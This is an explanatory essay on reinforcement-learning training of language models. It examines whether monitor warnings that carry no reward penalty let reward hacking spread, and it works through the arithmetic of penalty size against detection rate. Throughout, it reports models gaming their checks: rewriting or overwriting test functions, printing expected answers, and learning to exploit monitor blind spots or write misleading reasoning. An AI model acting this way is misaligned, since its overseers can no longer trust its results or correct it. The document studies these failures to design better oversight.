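# Whether warnings without consequences teach learning systems that violations are cheap

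## What counts as a warning, a penalty and a cost in training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may not measure what it is meant to, so developers often run a separate check for rule-breaking. When the check finds a violation, they can cut the score heavily, cut it slightly, or leave it alone and add a note. The worry about notes is familiar from schools, workplaces and traffic enforcement, where people who are warned but never penalised may conclude that they can break the rule without consequence. Whether a learning system learns something similar depends on details of training that these everyday examples leave out.

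Suppose a language model is learning to write code that passes a set of tests. It rewrites the tests so that any code passes, instead of solving the problem. A second model reads the attempt and writes "this is cheating", but the attempt still passes the tests and earns full reward, so the next round of training makes the same trick a little more likely.

The case is close to real ones. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes coding tasks in which an agent could edit the tests. The researchers told the agent in the prompt not to do this, but rewarded it whenever every test passed. They counted an attempt as cheating if the final code passed all the tests but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's edits to the tests. In the baseline version, a monitor read the agent's reasoning,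 but its verdict did not affect the reward. The paper also includes an example from the training of a frontier model, in which the agent noted that the tests checked only one function, judged that a real solution would be hard, and considered making a verification function always return true.

### How a score becomes behaviour

The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores the rollout, and that score becomes the *reward*. A *monitor* is a model or classifier that flags violations during training. A monitor's flag affects the reward only if a developer makes the reward depend on it.

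*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure in full, and the proxy reward that training uses instead. Hacking occurs when training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that score well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. Because the proxy compresses many qualities into one number, a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and a monitor is meant to tell them apart.

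*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a coding task whose prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the answer. If the model's response defines its own function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one and the true tests never run. A response earns 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for compiling, so a correct solution and a successful overwrite both earn 3.5, while an honest attempt that compiles but fails earns 0.5.

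They used two kinds of monitor. One is a language model that rates the response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. The other is a probe, a small classifier that scores the policy's internal activations from 0 to 1. A monitor fires when its score reaches a chosen threshold, and they generally aimed for one that would wrongly flag 5% of honest responses. Lowering the threshold raises the *detection rate*, the share of violations the monitor catches, but also causes more false alarms.

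The raw reward does not yet say which way training will push. That depends on the *advantage*: how much better or worse a rollout scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Wong and colleagues trained with *GRPO*, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The policy produces several rollouts for the same prompt, and the group supplies the baseline:

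advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In the basic version, every token of the rollout receives this same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of the group's spread, is usual but optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division biases training by giving some questions more weight than others.

Suppose a group has four rollouts: one overwrites the tests, one solves the problem, and two fail without cheating. The first two each get a reward of 3.5 and the two failures each get 0.5, so the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The overwrite and the real solution therefore each get an advantage of +1, and the failures each get −1. The update promotes cheating as much as solving the problem, and it discourages the honest attempts that failed.

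### Responses to a flagged violation

Suppose a monitor catches the overwrite. The table shows the possible responses, with penalties of half, one and two times the reward for correctness, the three sizes that Wong and colleagues tried.

| Response to the flag | Reward for the overwrite | Advantage of the overwrite | Advantage of the real solution | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
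| No response | 3.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| A comment | 3.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Screening | left out | none | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| Penalty of 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 6.0 | −2.5 | −1.41 | +1.41 | 0.00 |

A *warning* signals that a behaviour was a violation but does not by itself reduce the learner's reward. A comment is the simplest kind. The first two rows lead to the same update.

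*Screening* drops the flagged rollout from the update, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it. Wong and colleagues also exclude such rollouts from the group comparison, which changes the advantages of the others. If the monitor flags most of a group, few rollouts remain to compare and the policy learns little from that prompt. Violations that the monitor misses still receive full reward.

A *penalty* is a reduction in reward applied when a violation is detected, and *severity* is the size of that reduction. A penalty can lower the reward for a behavior without discouraging it. With a penalty of 1.5, the overwrite loses almost half its reward but still scores above the group average, so training still makes it more likely. Screening is more effective against the overwrite than this penalty, though most people would call screening milder. With a penalty of 3.0, the overwrite earns the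 same reward as an honest failure, and with 6.0 it earns less.

Some penalties grow with the monitor's score. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in generated code, gives a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing them, then subtracts the monitor's score (between 0 and 1) multiplied by a fixed weight. With a weight of 10, a pass that the monitor scores at 0.5 receives −4, far less than an honest failure that the monitor scores near 0. But an honest answer that the monitor scores at 0.2 loses 2 points, so a steep penalty also takes more reward from honest answers that the monitor wrongly suspects.

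A penalty is a cost to the learner only if it makes a violation less rewarding than complying. With the penalty of 1.5, cheating yields 2.0. An honest solution yields 3.5, so the penalty is a cost on problems the policy can solve. On problems it cannot solve, the honest alternative yields only 0.5, so cheating is still more rewarding. *Soft correction* is any response that leaves a violation at least as rewarding as complying, such as a warning, a comment or a penalty that is too small. Whether a given penalty is soft can therefore depend on how hard the problem is for the policy.

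Graders can produce soft correction without a monitor. In a medical task that Wong and colleagues built, an answer scores 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient's mistaken suggestion. The half mark imitates a grader swayed by *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy. Such a grader marks the wrong answer down, but a model that does not know the right diagnosis still scores higher by agreeing with the patient than by giving a different wrong answer.

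Criminologists who study deterrence separate the *certainty* of a punishment, meaning how likely an offender is to be caught and punished, from its *severity*. In training, the detection rate corresponds to certainty as long as every flag brings a penalty. If flags bring only warnings, a monitor could catch every violation and the certainty of punishment would still be zero. Whether a violation brings a net gain on average depends on both certainty and severity, although experiments on people suggest that the frequency of punishment matters more than its size.

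Developers have reasons to leave a flag out of the reward. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors that read it can catch things that the answer conceals. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists grading that reasoning directly among the clearest risks to such monitoring, because models may learn to write misleading reasoning. Developers can also use a flag without changing the reward. During the frontier run that Baker and colleagues describe, the team used what it found to patch the bugs that made cheating possible.

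### How a warning reaches the learner

The words "this is cheating" do not reach the policy if they go only into a log file. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that model-based graders often write out their thoughts before giving a score, but training typically discards the thoughts and keeps the number. In their example, a response that is "redundant but correct" and one that is compact but full of typos might both score 0.8.

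A warning becomes a penalty when it reaches the learner *through reward*, meaning that a developer converts the flag into a lower score and that score changes the model's weights. The penalty need not apply to the whole rollout. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, describes penalties that apply only to the tokens of a malformed tool call (a tool call is the command an agent issues to use an outside program). Such a narrow penalty gives the policy much more information about what went wrong than a single score for a long attempt.

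A warning can also arrive as text the model reads while it works. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) stress that the same words have different effects depending on when the model receives them. A message that step 3 contains an error may redirect the current attempt, but it doesn't change the weights or influence the next task unless the system stores it in memory. A judgment that one response is better than another can change the weights if developers train on it, and then it affects everything the model does afterwards.

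When a warning appears during a training task, both reading it and the reward that follows can affect the model's behaviour. Qwen's developers found agents trying to download the official fix for a software bug instead of writing one. They added a rule that blocks any command containing both a repository link and a network keyword such as `git` or `curl`, and the agent receives a message saying what is prohibited. This is more than a bare warning because the block also stops the agent from downloading the fix, so any change in behaviour could come from the message or from the failed command.

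Without the block, the agent could read the warning, try again and collect the reward. The training update would then favour the whole sequence, including carrying on after the warning, so warnings without consequences could plausibly teach the policy to carry on despite them.

Finally, a warning can reach the learner *through imitation*. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example text without needing a reward. If the examples show agents ignoring warnings, the model learns to continue a warning in the same way. Luo and colleagues use written feedback in a related way. They place the feedback before the instruction and train the model to produce the response that drew it, good or bad, then supply praise to get good responses. In this scheme, a critique serves as a label for a bad response, so giving the trained model that critique would produce more bad responses.

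*Inoculation prompting* is close to the opposite of a warning. Developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is permitted or requested, and remove that instruction afterwards. They hope the model will tie the behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it generally. In *Steering RL Training*, an earlier post by Wong and colleagues, the instruction is a system prompt that elicits reward hacking during training and is absent at test time.

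### Two claims about empty warnings

"Warnings without consequences teach that violations are cheap" can mean two different things. The *reinforcement claim* is that an unpunished violation becomes more common because it still earns reward, which would happen even without a warning. The *expectation claim* is that the learner learns to expect no consequences after a warning and carries that expectation into new situations, including ones where the warning is meant seriously.

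The reinforcement claim is fairly easy to test by training two copies of a policy on the same task with the same rewards, while a monitor flags violations in one run without changing the reward. If violations increase equally in both runs, and decrease when a penalty makes their advantage negative, the reward accounts for the behaviour.

The expectation claim requires more evidence. The policy must have been able to perceive the warnings, which rules out experiments that only logged them. A policy in such an experiment might still learn that violations go unpunished, but it would learn nothing about warnings. The test must also use a new task with a different violation and a differently worded warning, since otherwise the policy may just be repeating a trick that worked. It also needs a comparison policy that earned the same reward for the same violations but never saw a warning. If both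 policies then cheat on the new task at the same rate, training has taught them to cheat and the empty warnings added nothing. The expectation claim is supported only if the policy with a history of empty warnings responds less to the new warning than the comparison policy does.

Behaviour during training cannot show which rule a system has learned, because several rules can fit the same history of rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The paper studies whether models seek reward for its own sake by giving them contrasting beliefs. This approach could be adapted to warnings by teaching one copy of a policy that warnings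 precede penalties and another that they never do, then giving both the same warning on an unfamiliar task. If the copies behaved differently, that would show that the policy acts on what it expects to follow a warning. Showing that empty warnings in training had created such an expectation would still require a comparison with a policy that never saw them.

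## Theory: when a violation still pays

A short inequality captures the reinforcement claim. Suppose a violation always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 1 with probability q and otherwise earns 0. The monitor catches a violation with probability d, and training subtracts a fine F each time it does. On average a violation is worth 1 − dF and an honest attempt is worth q, so violating pays whenever

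1 − dF > q

To make it stop paying, F must exceed (1 − q) ÷ d.

When the policy started hacking in the coding task that Wong and colleagues built, it was solving about 35% of the problems. With q = 0.35 and a monitor that catches nine violations in ten, F must exceed about 0.72 to deter violations, so a penalty smaller than the reward is enough. With a monitor that catches one in ten, F must exceed 6.5. A warning sets F to zero, so violating has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on every problem the policy isn't certain to solve.

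Deterring violations takes larger fines on harder problems. If the policy never solves a problem, the fine must exceed 1.1 under one monitor and 10 under the other, but if it solves the problem nine times in ten, the thresholds fall to 0.11 and 1. Cancelling the reward for a caught violation is equivalent to a fine of 1, which at q = 0.35 deters violations only if the monitor catches more than 65% of them.

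False alarms raise the threshold. If the monitor wrongly flags a share a of honest attempts, F must exceed (1 − q) ÷ (d − a). Wong and colleagues give the figures for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for correctness. A hack is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt is worth 0.5 for compiling, plus 0.35 × 3.0 for the chance of a correct answer, minus 0.1 × 3.0 for false alarms, or about 1.25. Honest attempts therefore earn slightly more on average than hacks. A monitor that is right only half the time penalizes honest attempts as often as hacks, so no penalty is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

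### The economics of certainty and severity

The same reasoning underlies the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from other uses of their time and resources. If an offence brings income Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is

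p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the utility a person gets from a given income. For someone who is neutral about risk, U is a straight line and the comparison depends only on the average income, Y − pf. With Y = 1, this is the 1 − dF of the training example. Better-paid legal work reduces offending in Becker's model without any change in punishment, just as a higher q reduces the appeal of cheating.

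Only the product of the detection rate p and the fine f matters to a risk-neutral offender. A detection rate of 0.9 with a fine of 0.72 and a detection rate of 0.1 with a fine of 6.5 both take away about 0.65 on average. Becker draws the awkward conclusion that, because catching offenders uses resources, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral people would be to catch almost none of them and impose enormous fines on the few who are caught. The training equivalent is a monitor that uses few resources and rarely fires, backed by a huge penalty.

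Whether a violation pays depends partly on the offender's attitude to risk. At the same average cost, a rare large fine deters people who dislike risk more than a frequent small one does, and the reverse is true for people who like risk. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of punishment deters more than its size. In the model, that view implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

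### Charges that come back

The fine in the inequality is permanent. A developer could instead deduct reward when an agent enters a forbidden state and restore it when the agent leaves. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a class of additions to reward, called *potential-based shaping*, that leave the best policy unchanged.

The method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, training adds

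γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Only those of the first and last states remain, so if every attempt ends in a state with potential 0, all paths from the same start gain or lose the same total.

Suppose the start and the end have potential 0, the state "tests overwritten" has potential −2, and γ is 0.9. Overwriting the tests adds a penalty of 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8. Finishing the attempt then adds a bonus of 0 − (−2) = +2. The bonus arrives one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and cancels the penalty. In a log of individual steps, the penalty looks severe, at nearly twice the reward for passing. But cheating is still worth as much as before, and a potential of −200 would not change that. This is a formal model of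 a warning with no net consequence, like a reprimand that an employer later removes from the record.

The refund has to match the charge. If the attempt ends without a refund, the charge becomes an ordinary penalty. If the refund is too large, the agent can gain reward by breaking the rule and then repairing the damage. With a charge of 1 for overwriting the tests and a bonus of 2 for restoring them, each round trip earns 1, so the agent does best by repeatedly overwriting and restoring them. Similarly, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng and colleagues trace several such failures to rewards that do not come from a potential.

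The course notes *Reward Shaping* also report a proof that, under a technical assumption about how the environment moves between states, only potential-based additions to the reward preserve the best policies. The notes cite a 2012 extension to potentials that change over time, so a penalty can vary during training and still cancel out.

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how a learner reaches it. A method that assigns credit to individual steps might respond to the penalty for a while. Basic GRPO uses one total reward for the whole rollout, so without discounting, the penalty and its later reversal cancel before GRPO compares the rollouts in a group.

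### How GRPO limits severity

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, which in theory makes the learner risk-neutral. A rare large penalty should then work as well as a frequent small one with the same average. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, breaks that equivalence.

Take a group of 16 rollouts that would all earn the same reward, and subtract a fine F from one of them. The group average falls by F/16. The fined rollout is now 15F/16 below the average and each of the others is F/16 above it, while the standard deviation is √15 × F/16. Every one of these quantities is proportional to F, so the division cancels it:

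- advantage of the fined rollout = −√15 ≈ −3.87
- advantage of each other rollout = 1/√15 ≈ +0.26

A fine of 0.01 and a fine of 1,000 lead to the same update. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only for fines of about that size. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to avoid rare disasters, makes the general point that once the penalty dominates the group's spread of rewards, the violator's advantage approaches a value that depends only on the group's size.

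In a tied group, then, even a tiny penalty has full force. A warning has no effect, because the 16 rewards stay equal and every advantage is zero. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) use this property to teach agents rules that don't affect whether a task succeeds, such as not phoning people outside business hours. When every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, the outcome gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a penalty on forbidden actions makes the rewards differ. They also keep the outcome reward, because an agent trained only on penalties can learn to do nothing.

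In a group with 15 honest failures, each with a reward of 0, and one caught violation with a reward of 1 − F, the violation is again the only response with a different reward. Its advantage is therefore +3.87 if it ranks above the failures and −3.87 if it ranks below them. The advantage is +3.87 with no fine and also with a fine of 0.5 or 0.99, so taking away 99% of the reward has no more effect than a warning. With a fine of 1.01, it switches to −3.87. On problems that the policy cannot solve honestly, a fine therefore discourages violations only if it makes a caught violation rank below an honest failure.

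Groups that include some honest solutions respond more gradually. The table gives the advantages in a group with five honest solutions, ten honest failures and one caught violation.

| Fine | Caught violation | Each honest solution | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | +0.34 | +1.43 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.67 | +1.48 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −2.24 | +1.34 | −0.45 |
| 6.5 | −3.69 | +0.69 | +0.02 |
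| 100 | −3.87 | +0.29 | +0.24 |

The violation's advantage turns negative once its reward falls below the average of the other 15 rollouts, which here is one third. Beyond that point, each increase in the fine adds less pressure against cheating and makes the update distinguish less between solving the problem and failing it honestly. With a fine of 100, the update reinforces an honest failure almost as strongly as a solution.

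This cap on severity makes certainty matter more than it does in the break-even inequality. In the group with 15 honest failures, any fine above 1 gives a caught violation an advantage of −3.87, while a missed one gets +3.87. On average, training therefore discourages the violation only if the monitor catches more than half of such cases. At a detection rate of 10%, a fine above 10 would be enough under the inequality, but no fine is enough under GRPO. If five of the other 15 rollouts solve the problem, a very large fine needs a detection rate of about 25%. If all 15 solve it, a missed violation only ties with them, so any detection rate above zero is enough. These figures assume one violation per group, which is most likely when the behaviour is still rare.

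Dong and colleagues study a problem with a similar structure. An agent can carry out a request directly or, at a small loss of reward, first check for a hidden hazard present in about one in ten episodes. Acting directly earns more reward when nothing goes wrong. A larger penalty has no effect on groups without an accident, so training on those groups keeps reinforcing the policy's tendency to skip the check. Even with penalties eight times as large, most hazardous episodes ended in harm.

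Their alternative, TAP, makes training risk-averse. It standardizes the rewards, then weights each rollout exponentially more as its reward falls, so the worst rollouts dominate the update. At their setting, a missed violation among 15 honest failures gets an advantage of about +1, while a detected one that ranks below them gets about −15. Detecting roughly 6% of violations would then be enough to cancel the expected advantage of a violation, compared with 50% under GRPO.

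Results also change if training subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the tied group, the fined rollout then gets −0.94F and the others +0.06F, so doubling the fine doubles its effect. In a group with a single violation, the violation's average advantage becomes

(15/16) × (1 − dF − q)

where q is now the share of the other 15 rollouts that solve the problem. This is positive exactly when the break-even inequality holds, so severity and certainty are interchangeable again. The drawback is that one heavily fined rollout can dominate an update. Developers often clip large updates to keep training stable, and doing so puts a new cap on severity.

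### Setting a limit instead of a fine

Choosing a fine from the inequality requires knowing q and d, and both can change during training. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the developer instead sets a limit on the average cost of violations, and an algorithm adjusts the fine. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the policy maximizes

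average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

while the algorithm adjusts λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. The multiplier works like a fine that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the policy keeps to it. A common version adds the size of the excess, multiplied by a step size, after each round of training.

Suppose the limit is 1% of rollouts flagged by the monitor, the step size is 1, and the policy currently cheats every time. With a detection rate of 0.9, the flagged share exceeds the limit by 0.89, so λ passes the break-even value of 0.72 after one update. With a detection rate of 0.1, the excess is 0.09, and λ takes 73 updates to pass the break-even value, which is now 6.5. Because the limit counts only the cheating that the monitor catches, a policy that cheats in 10% of rollouts stays within it at a detection rate of 0.1.

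The multiplier tends to lag behind the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the usual pattern, in which the policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is small, becomes too cautious once it has grown, and swings between the two. The break-even inequality suggests one reason. A perfect reward maximizer would always cheat when the penalty is below the threshold and never when it is above, so no fixed penalty would hold it at a violation rate of, say, 5%. Belouadah and colleagues also note that fixed penalties need careful tuning and often have to be large. When the compliant behaviour takes a long time to discover, the multiplier keeps growing in the meantime, and *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that the resulting updates can become large enough to destabilize training. Its remedy is to rescale the weights on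 the reward and the constraints so that they always add up to 1.

Combining a multiplier with GRPO brings back the problem of standardization. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training combines reward and violations into one score and then standardizes it, the effective weight on a constraint becomes the multiplier times the spread of that constraint's violations, divided by the spread of the combined score. This can make the weight too large or too small. In a small grid world with lava to avoid, the policy hardly used the 1% of violations it was allowed, although the multipliers were small. In a driving task, the multiplier for staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the policy still missed the target.

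Their solution is to standardize reward and violations separately, then combine them. In the group with 15 honest failures, a caught violation gains 3.87 for its reward and loses 3.87 times the multiplier's weight relative to the reward's, so the multiplier again controls the severity of the penalty. However, rare disasters remain just as rare under this method. Dong and colleagues also found that a Lagrangian version of GRPO still left every agent they tested more harmful than before training.

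Can a finite penalty guarantee that a policy keeps to its limit? Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, give the policy a running total of the costs it has incurred, and fine every attempt whose total exceeds the limit. They prove that the average cost stays within the limit if the multiplier is at least

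(best reward with no limit − best reward when no attempt may exceed the limit) ÷ slack

The numerator is the extra reward that breaking the rule makes possible, like 1 − q in the break-even inequality. The slack is the gap between the limit and the most that attempts within the limit can add to the average cost. When the limit is zero, there is no slack, so the formula gives no finite penalty that is guaranteed to work. A related bound covers limits on the chance that an attempt goes over. Reducing the permitted chance from 10% to 1% makes the sufficient penalty ten times as large. These bounds are cautious, so a smaller penalty may work. In the break-even example, a finite fine makes every violation unprofitable.

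### Putting the rule before the reward

A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. If success is worth 10 instead of 1, whether honest or not, the break-even penalty is ten times as high. A developer who cannot bound the rewards in advance may prefer to rank rule-following above reward. The learner then chooses the option with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to break ties, which is called *lexicographic* selection. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses this method in a design that pairs a learning agent with a supervisor that works out which norms apply.

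Under a lexicographic ordering that puts compliance first, no reward can make up for a violation. Suppose the monitor catches one violation in ten and never flags an honest attempt. Cheating then ranks below honesty, even if it earns a million times as much reward. But the ordering must apply to expected violations. Ranking each finished rollout by whether the monitor flagged it is much weaker, because a missed violation still counts as compliant. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty above 1 already produces this weaker ranking, which fails under GRPO when detection rates are low.

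The same strictness makes false alarms a problem. If the monitor flags 5% of honest attempts but never flags an agent that does nothing, the lexicographic choice is to do nothing, however large the reward for the task. Estimates of expected violations are also noisy, so exact ties are rare and reward might almost never affect the choice. Treating small differences as ties would help, but it would also allow some violations.

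Strict priority can also weaken the learning signal. In the driving task, Girgis and colleagues tried a score that drops to zero after any serious violation. A policy trained on this score did worse than one trained with adjustable multipliers, and they argue that dropping to zero removes the information the policy needs to improve gradually. Alcaraz identifies a different weakness, *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the norms instead of following them as their designer intended. If a norm has an exception, the agent may be able to create the circumstances in which the exception applies. Ranking the norm above every reward doesn't prevent this, because the agent has technically complied.

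### What the formulas leave out

The break-even inequality assumes that the policy tries both options often enough to learn their value, but in real training this depends on exploration. A policy that has never overwritten the tests cannot learn from a penalty for doing so, and one that nearly always overwrites them rarely produces an honest solution. If only 1% of its rollouts are honest, about 15% of groups of 16 contain an honest attempt. If honest attempts succeed with probability q = 0.35, about 5% of groups contain an honest solution. A penalty introduced at that stage may be large enough to satisfy the inequality and still leave training with almost nothing better to reinforce. q also changes as the policy learns, so cheating can become established early on problems where honesty would later have earned more reward.

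The formulas also treat the detection rate as fixed. Wong and colleagues tested this assumption with simulated monitors whose errors were random, which gave the policy no pattern to exploit. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor has consistent blind spots, and a policy can learn to exploit them. If the policy learns to write its answers in a way that lowers detection from 0.9 to 0.1, the break-even fine rises from 0.72 to 6.5, and fines between those two values no longer deter the violation.

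The theory also doesn't cover generalization. The rewards earned in training don't determine which rule a policy has learned, as with the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A policy that has stopped tampering with tests may refrain everywhere, or only in the kinds of task where training has penalized it. The inequality supports the reinforcement claim but has no term for what a policy might come to expect after a warning.

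## Training experiments that vary the size and frequency of penalties

The break-even inequality predicts that penalties will fail when they are too small or too rare, and work once a violation earns less on average than an honest attempt. In 2026, four groups of researchers trained language models under penalties of different sizes, and some also varied how often they applied the penalties. None of the models read warnings about their violations. A flag affected them only by lowering their score, so these experiments bear on the reinforcement claim but do not test the expectation claim.

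### Light and infrequent penalties

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model answered without writing out its reasoning and initially solved about 20% of the problems. Each run lasted 400 updates, and each update compared 16 responses to each of 16 problems. The researchers repeated every setting with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. The prompt didn't suggest overwriting `run_tests()`, so the model had to discover that trick itself.

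A run counted as hacking if successful overwrites came to outnumber correct solutions. The count also includes a few runs in which the model nearly stopped giving correct answers. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run. With the standard penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for a correct solution, it still hacked in most runs, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model. The models from these runs ended up only slightly better at programming than the untrained model, or slightly worse.

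The researchers then tried penalties half and twice that size and varied the threshold at which the monitor fires. They had trained the probe on examples of deception unrelated to these problems, so its intended false-alarm rate did not hold for coding. The table shows how each monitor performed on a set of coding responses before it influenced training. The last column applies the break-even formula that accounts for false alarms, again at a solve rate of 35%.

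| Monitor | Overwrites caught | Honest responses flagged | Break-even penalty, as a multiple of the correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, intended false alarms 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 5.3 |
| Probe, intended false alarms 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.6 |
| Probe, intended false alarms 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 1.3 |
| Language model (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 1.0 |

At the standard, middle threshold, only the largest of the three penalties is big enough. Moving the threshold does not make the standard penalty sufficient, because a strict probe misses 87% of overwrites and a lenient one flags so many honest responses that honesty loses much of its advantage. The language model is almost exactly at the break-even point, so even a small loss of accuracy during training would make overwriting worthwhile.

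The results broadly follow this order. Hacking did not decline when the penalty was light or the monitor rarely fired, and it became less common as the penalty or the detection rate rose. Under light penalties, the policy learned to overwrite the tests despite being penalized occasionally, rather than learning to fool the monitor. The inequality predicts this when a violation still increases expected reward.

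To compare their settings on one scale, the researchers divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. Fewer runs hacked when this ratio was higher (r = −0.65). But the policy has hardly begun to overwrite tests by then, so nearly everything the monitor flags is honest work. The ratio therefore measures how much a monitor affects the reward in general, and because it combines the severity of penalties with their frequency, it can't show which matters more. A monitor whose penalties dominated the reward also gave the policy a stronger incentive to learn to evade it.

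With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, their comparison gives an average reward of 0.8 for an overwrite and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, assuming the policy solves 35% of the problems. At 20%, the solve rate when training began, the two options earn the same. Timing therefore matters too, because a policy that discovers the overwrite early loses little reward by adopting it, while one that discovers it later already earns more from honest attempts. At the 35% solve rate, halving the penalty raises the average rewards to 2.15 for an overwrite and 1.40 for an honest attempt, while doubling it lowers them to −1.9 and 0.95.

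These findings revise the group's preliminary results from December 2025, in which a probe-based penalty almost eliminated hacking across three seeds and 200 updates. The later runs used ten seeds and lasted twice as long, and the model hacked in most of them despite a probe penalty. The group had also switched to a different kind of probe, which may explain part of the change. Still, three short runs were too few to show that the penalty was enough to prevent hacking.

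### Ranking a shortcut below an honest failure

In the LeetCode task, a caught overwrite scores higher than an honest failure under the light penalty, the same under the standard penalty, and lower only under the heavy penalty.

*HACKTRACE* tests this boundary over a wider range. Its agent, Qwen3-8B, gets three turns to solve a competitive programming problem and sees the results of some tests after each turn. It cannot edit the tests, but it can write a program that prints the expected answers. The prompt tells the agent to pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and names this trick as acceptable, because under a neutral prompt the agent took a shortcut in only 0.9% of attempts. The experiment therefore studies how to suppress a shortcut the agent readily takes, and provides little evidence of how often the behaviour arises unprompted.

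The penalty was the monitor's score multiplied by a fixed weight. The researchers trained each policy for 120 updates and regularly tested it on 60 new problems. Some policies trained only on problems with correct tests. Others also trained on copies of the same problems in which a visible test required a wrong answer, so a policy could pass only by taking a shortcut. The table gives the results for one version of the monitor. The second column shows the reward that remains after the penalty when a shortcut succeeds and the monitor scores it at 0.95.

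| Penalty weight | Reward left to the shortcut | Training problems | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | some impossible | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | some impossible | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | some impossible | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −8.50 | some impossible | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| 0 | 1.00 | correct tests | 85.1% | 8.3% |
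| 2 | −0.90 | correct tests | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| 10 | −8.50 | correct tests | 4.7% | 28.7% |

Taking away half the reward for a detected shortcut made no difference. An honest failure receives about 0, so the detected shortcut still scored much higher. At a penalty weight of 1, the shortcut keeps almost none of its reward, but when the other attempts in the group are failures, GRPO reinforces a shortcut that scores 0.05 above them as strongly as one that scores 1 above them.

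Cheating fell to a few percent once the shortcut ranked clearly below an honest failure. Increasing the weight from 2 to 10 had no consistent benefit, as expected from the cap on severity under GRPO. Cheating was slightly more common at 10 than at 2 with the monitor in the table (4.7% against 2.4%), but slightly less common with a retrained version (1.5% against 3.0%). Weights of 1 and below appear only in the runs with impossible problems, so the first four rows give the cleanest comparison.

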